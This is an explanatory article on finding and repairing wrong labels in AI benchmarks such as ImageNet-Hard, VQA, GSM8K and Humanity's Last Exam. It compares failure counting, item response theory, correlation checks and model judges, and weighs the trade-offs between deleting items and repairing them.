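The figures for yes/no questions are tiny because of Guo's definition. If everyone answers "yes" or "no", one of the two must have at least five votes, so even a five-to-five split does not count as disputed. Under Gurari and Grauman's nine-of-ten rule, about a quarter of yes/no questions show disagreement. An auditor who used Guo's definition alone would miss almost all of those disagreements.

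Model failure also missed many disputed answers of the other types. The questions that all six models failed made up 13.4% of the sample, and 66% of them were disputed, a little under half of all the disputed questions. An auditor who already has ten answers per question should therefore start with those answers. Model failure is more useful for benchmarks that store only one answer per question.

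### Results on benchmarks built to be hard

Guo measured wrong labels or disputed answers in four benchmarks whose builders had deliberately chosen difficult items.

| Benchmark | How its builders chose items | Bad labels | Ordinary benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard (images from ImageNet) | CLIP, an image-text model, failed on 324 different crops | 32% wrong | 11.1% wrong |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 models failed, then people selected clear images | 10% wrong | 11.1% wrong |
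| VQA-CE | Simple shortcuts, such as guessing from a few words, gave the wrong answer | 40.2% disputed | 19.2% disputed |
| AdVQA | People wrote questions that fooled a model, then others checked them | 10.5% disputed | 19.2% disputed |

The two benchmarks with the lowest rates both had people review the items that models failed. For AdVQA, at least two people had to confirm that a question could be answered from the picture. Guo had expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA, and offered this review as an explanation only after seeing the result. Human review is not always enough. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet almost a third of its images from ImageNet still had no correct label.

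The ImageNet-A figure is also uncertain. One volunteer judged 200 of its images and marked 60 as unclear. If the labels on all 60 were wrong, the error rate would be 37% instead of 10%.

### How item response theory exposes a bad label

Counting failures treats weak and strong models alike. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, also considers which models fail. It estimates each model's ability and how the chance of giving the stored answer to each question changes with ability. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per question:

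P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model of ability θ gives the stored answer. The question's difficulty is b, and a controls how quickly P changes when θ is near b. The value c is the chance for a very weak model, about 0.25 if it guesses among four options. The value d is the chance for an extremely strong model.

On a good question, d is close to 1, even if it is so hard that only the best models get it right. If the stored answer is wrong, strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, so d is close to 0. The table shows both cases for a four-option question with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25. Ability is measured in standard deviations from the average model.

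| Model's ability | Correct label (d = 1) | Wrong label (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 34% | 22% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 1 | 91% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | Less than 1% |

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from questions whose results were consistent with the overall ranking of models. They then fitted a curve to each question with d fixed at 1 and another with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d at 0 fitted better.

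They applied the method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Three contain factual multiple-choice questions, and in the other four, a model chooses the best of two or more responses to a prompt. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out the subjective ones, 95% were mislabeled.

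The 3% still amounts to roughly 550 bad items because so many items were unflagged. The method therefore missed about four in ten of the bad items.

These rates also rely on GPT-5.4's judgments rather than a full human review. GPT-5.4 judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against them. It was one of the 114 models used to rank suspicious items, but removing it barely changed the ranking. A mistake shared by most strong models would be a more serious problem, because the audit would count it as a success. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

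The method can flag correct labels when questions are hard. It flagged six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. Land and Bikel assumed that these labels were correct, because checking them requires specialist knowledge. On such questions, weak models guess while stronger ones may settle on the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a bad label. Some of the six labels may be wrong, but only an expert can tell which.

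Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the stored answer worked nearly as well as the full method. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% were mislabeled, compared with 95% for the full method. The full method also needs many models. When Land and Bikel cut the panel from 114 models to seven, the share of mislabeled items in the method's top 100 fell from 98% to 71%, slightly below the share from a simple count of failures.

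Questions that every model answers the same way provide no information for item response theory, so the researchers had to exclude them. They manually checked the 27 questions on which every general-purpose model disagreed with the benchmark's answer, and judged 22 to be mislabeled and five to be subjective.

### Wrong labels and faulty grading

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for benchmark questions that do not fit with the rest. If all the questions measure the same ability, models that answer one correctly should tend to answer the others correctly. A question is therefore suspicious if its average correlation with the others is low or negative.

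One such question, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asked for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" to test whether models would write a harmful stereotype. "Bird" was meant as slang for a woman, but models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

Truong and colleagues gave experts the 50 questions their method ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had real flaws. The method's precision on GSM8K improved as they added models and model developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

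They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to review the first 100 GSM8K questions and inspected the results themselves. About 30 questions were invalid. Of these, 93.3% (about 28) had grading faults, 3.3% (about one) were ambiguous and 3.3% (about one) had wrong stored answers. In one problem, the grading program accepted "$7" as the total cost of a purchase but rejected "$7.00".

The 30% is an error rate for one leaderboard's grading program, not for GSM8K's labels, and a better program could remove most of the faults without changing the benchmark. The sample is also small. An earlier revision found 88 ambiguous questions or wrong answers among 997, a much higher rate than two in 100.

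Even a few bad questions can change how models rank when most scores are close to perfect. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second after it.

### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. Its builders kept questions that models at the time could not answer. Selecting questions this way also collects bad labels. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams of experts checked every question and tried to repair the faulty ones.

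The experts accepted a question unchanged only if they found positive evidence that both the question and its answer were sound. They also had several models attempt each question eight times. Consistent failure by strong models could prompt another expert review, but it did not count as proof of an error. Two teams then independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and other experts chose or combined the proposals. A repair could not change what the question was meant to test.

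| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes questions for which only the explanation accompanying the answer was revised, so it is not the share of questions with wrong answers. Changes to explanations do not affect scores. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and by about 8 to 11 points across the whole exam. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the exam's questions had a change to their wording or answer.

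GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52%, taking it from behind two other models to first place. On the whole exam, the seven models in the published results kept the same order, except for two that had been tied. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Correct repairs should raise scores, but scores would also rise if reviewers accepted the models' answers too readily, since models proposed some of the repairs. The experts' evidence for each repair is therefore a better test of its quality than the gain in scores.

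### How well model judges find errors

Model judges can review questions much faster than experts, but their accuracy varies with the task. When o1 judged a GSM8K question invalid, it was correct 98% of the time. Most of those faults were easy to confirm from the models' responses, because the judge only had to recognize that "$7.00" and "$7" are the same amount.

Guo's two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed that the label was wrong for only one of the 14 ImageNet-A images that the volunteer had found to be mislabeled. They did much better on the ImageNet-Hard images from other sources, where they found about two thirds of the errors. A low error count from model judges is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has few wrong labels, unless people have checked the judges on similar items.

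Model judges are also unreliable on broader aspects of question quality. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules for writing good questions, such as having only one correct option. The best judge's agreement with a human expert was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a separate set of exam questions written for students, its agreement score was 0.33.

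### The danger of removing flagged items

Deleting every flagged question is quick, but it can bias the benchmark toward the models used to flag them. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If an auditor deletes the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 100% on the rest while B still scores 80%. Flagging with a large and varied panel of models reduces this bias, but it can still favor those models over a new model with different strengths.

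ImageNet-Hard shows the opposite effect. Its builders kept the images that one version of CLIP misclassified, and that version ranked last of the 103 models Guo tested. It rose to 98th after Guo added corrected answers.

Model judges could cause a similar bias. When Balepur and colleagues discarded questions with at least two writing errors, models moved by up to two places in a ranking of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. It was also the most accurate judge of writing errors overall, so it probably helped choose which questions to discard. But it also rose to second when the researchers discarded the same number of questions at random, so its rise to first doesn't prove that it favored itself.

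Removing suspect questions can also discard valid ones because they are hard. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept the 444 that both relabelings confirmed as showing only the labeled object. Other models scored an average of 22% on all 5,735 photographs and 44% on the 444. An automatic filter would have discarded these 444 photographs, even though they are valid, difficult test items.

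Deleting disputed questions also changes the mix of questions. If VQA's second version has about the same mix of answer types as the first, deleting them all would raise the share of yes/no questions from 38% to about 47%. In Humanity's Last Exam, uncertain answers were especially common among the unverified questions in physics, engineering and the humanities. Deleting the questions with uncertain answers would shift the exam toward subjects whose answers are easier to check.

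Deleting questions that correlate poorly with the rest has a similar drawback. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a sound question can correlate negatively with the others if it depends on a different skill. Removing such questions would make a benchmark more consistent but narrower.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what is wrong with the question.

| Repair | When it fits | Example |
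|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer | The question is clear and outside evidence supports one answer | Replace 150 apples with 240 |
| Fix the grading | The stored answer is right but the program rejects an equivalent | Accept "$7.00" for "$7" |
| Rewrite the question | The intended meaning is known but the wording is unclear or incomplete | State how an hourly price increases |
| Keep several answers | More than one answer is valid | Accept any object that the photograph clearly shows |
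| Remove the question | It has no defensible answer and nobody can repair it | A question about a missing chart |
| Mark it as uncertain | Experts can't yet decide | The 689 unresolved exam questions |

Correcting a wrong answer is usually best when the evidence is clear, because it preserves the question and its difficulty. However, other benchmarks may have copied the old answer. A calculus problem about a hawk dropping its prey originally had the correct answer, 209.1 meters. MMLU-Pro turned it into a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer as 198.7. JudgeBench, a test of model judges, copied the mistake, so fixing MMLU-Pro alone would leave the error in JudgeBench.

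Rewriting questions is riskier because it can introduce new errors. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to repair the writing errors in questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. Adding answer options can also create problems. MMLU-Pro's builders used a model to write extra wrong options for questions from an older benchmark, MMLU. One question asked how an element's atomic number changes, and the correct answer was "zero". The model added "does not change" as a wrong option, although it means the same thing.

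In another GSM8K problem, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour, and each later hour is "twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if each later hour is twice the first, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. The builder can either accept both totals or rewrite the question to specify one. Accepting both preserves the original wording, but the question can no longer show which reading a model uses. If a question asks for an opinion, the builder should keep the share of people who gave each answer, because a list of acceptable answers would not show how opinions are split.

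Benchmark builders who add correct answers should also remove the wrong ones. Guo first added the correct classes to the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet, but still accepted the original labels. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only objects that were in the photograph, and left out photographs with no valid class, the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Many answers that the old labels had marked wrong were now counted as correct, but almost as many were now counted as wrong because they named objects that were not there.

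Questions that a builder removes are worth keeping in a separate file, because a model that reproduces many known mistakes may have trained on the benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the benchmarks that compare responses, while similar models agreed with 38%. However, a model like this could instead have learned the same faulty preferences from other data.
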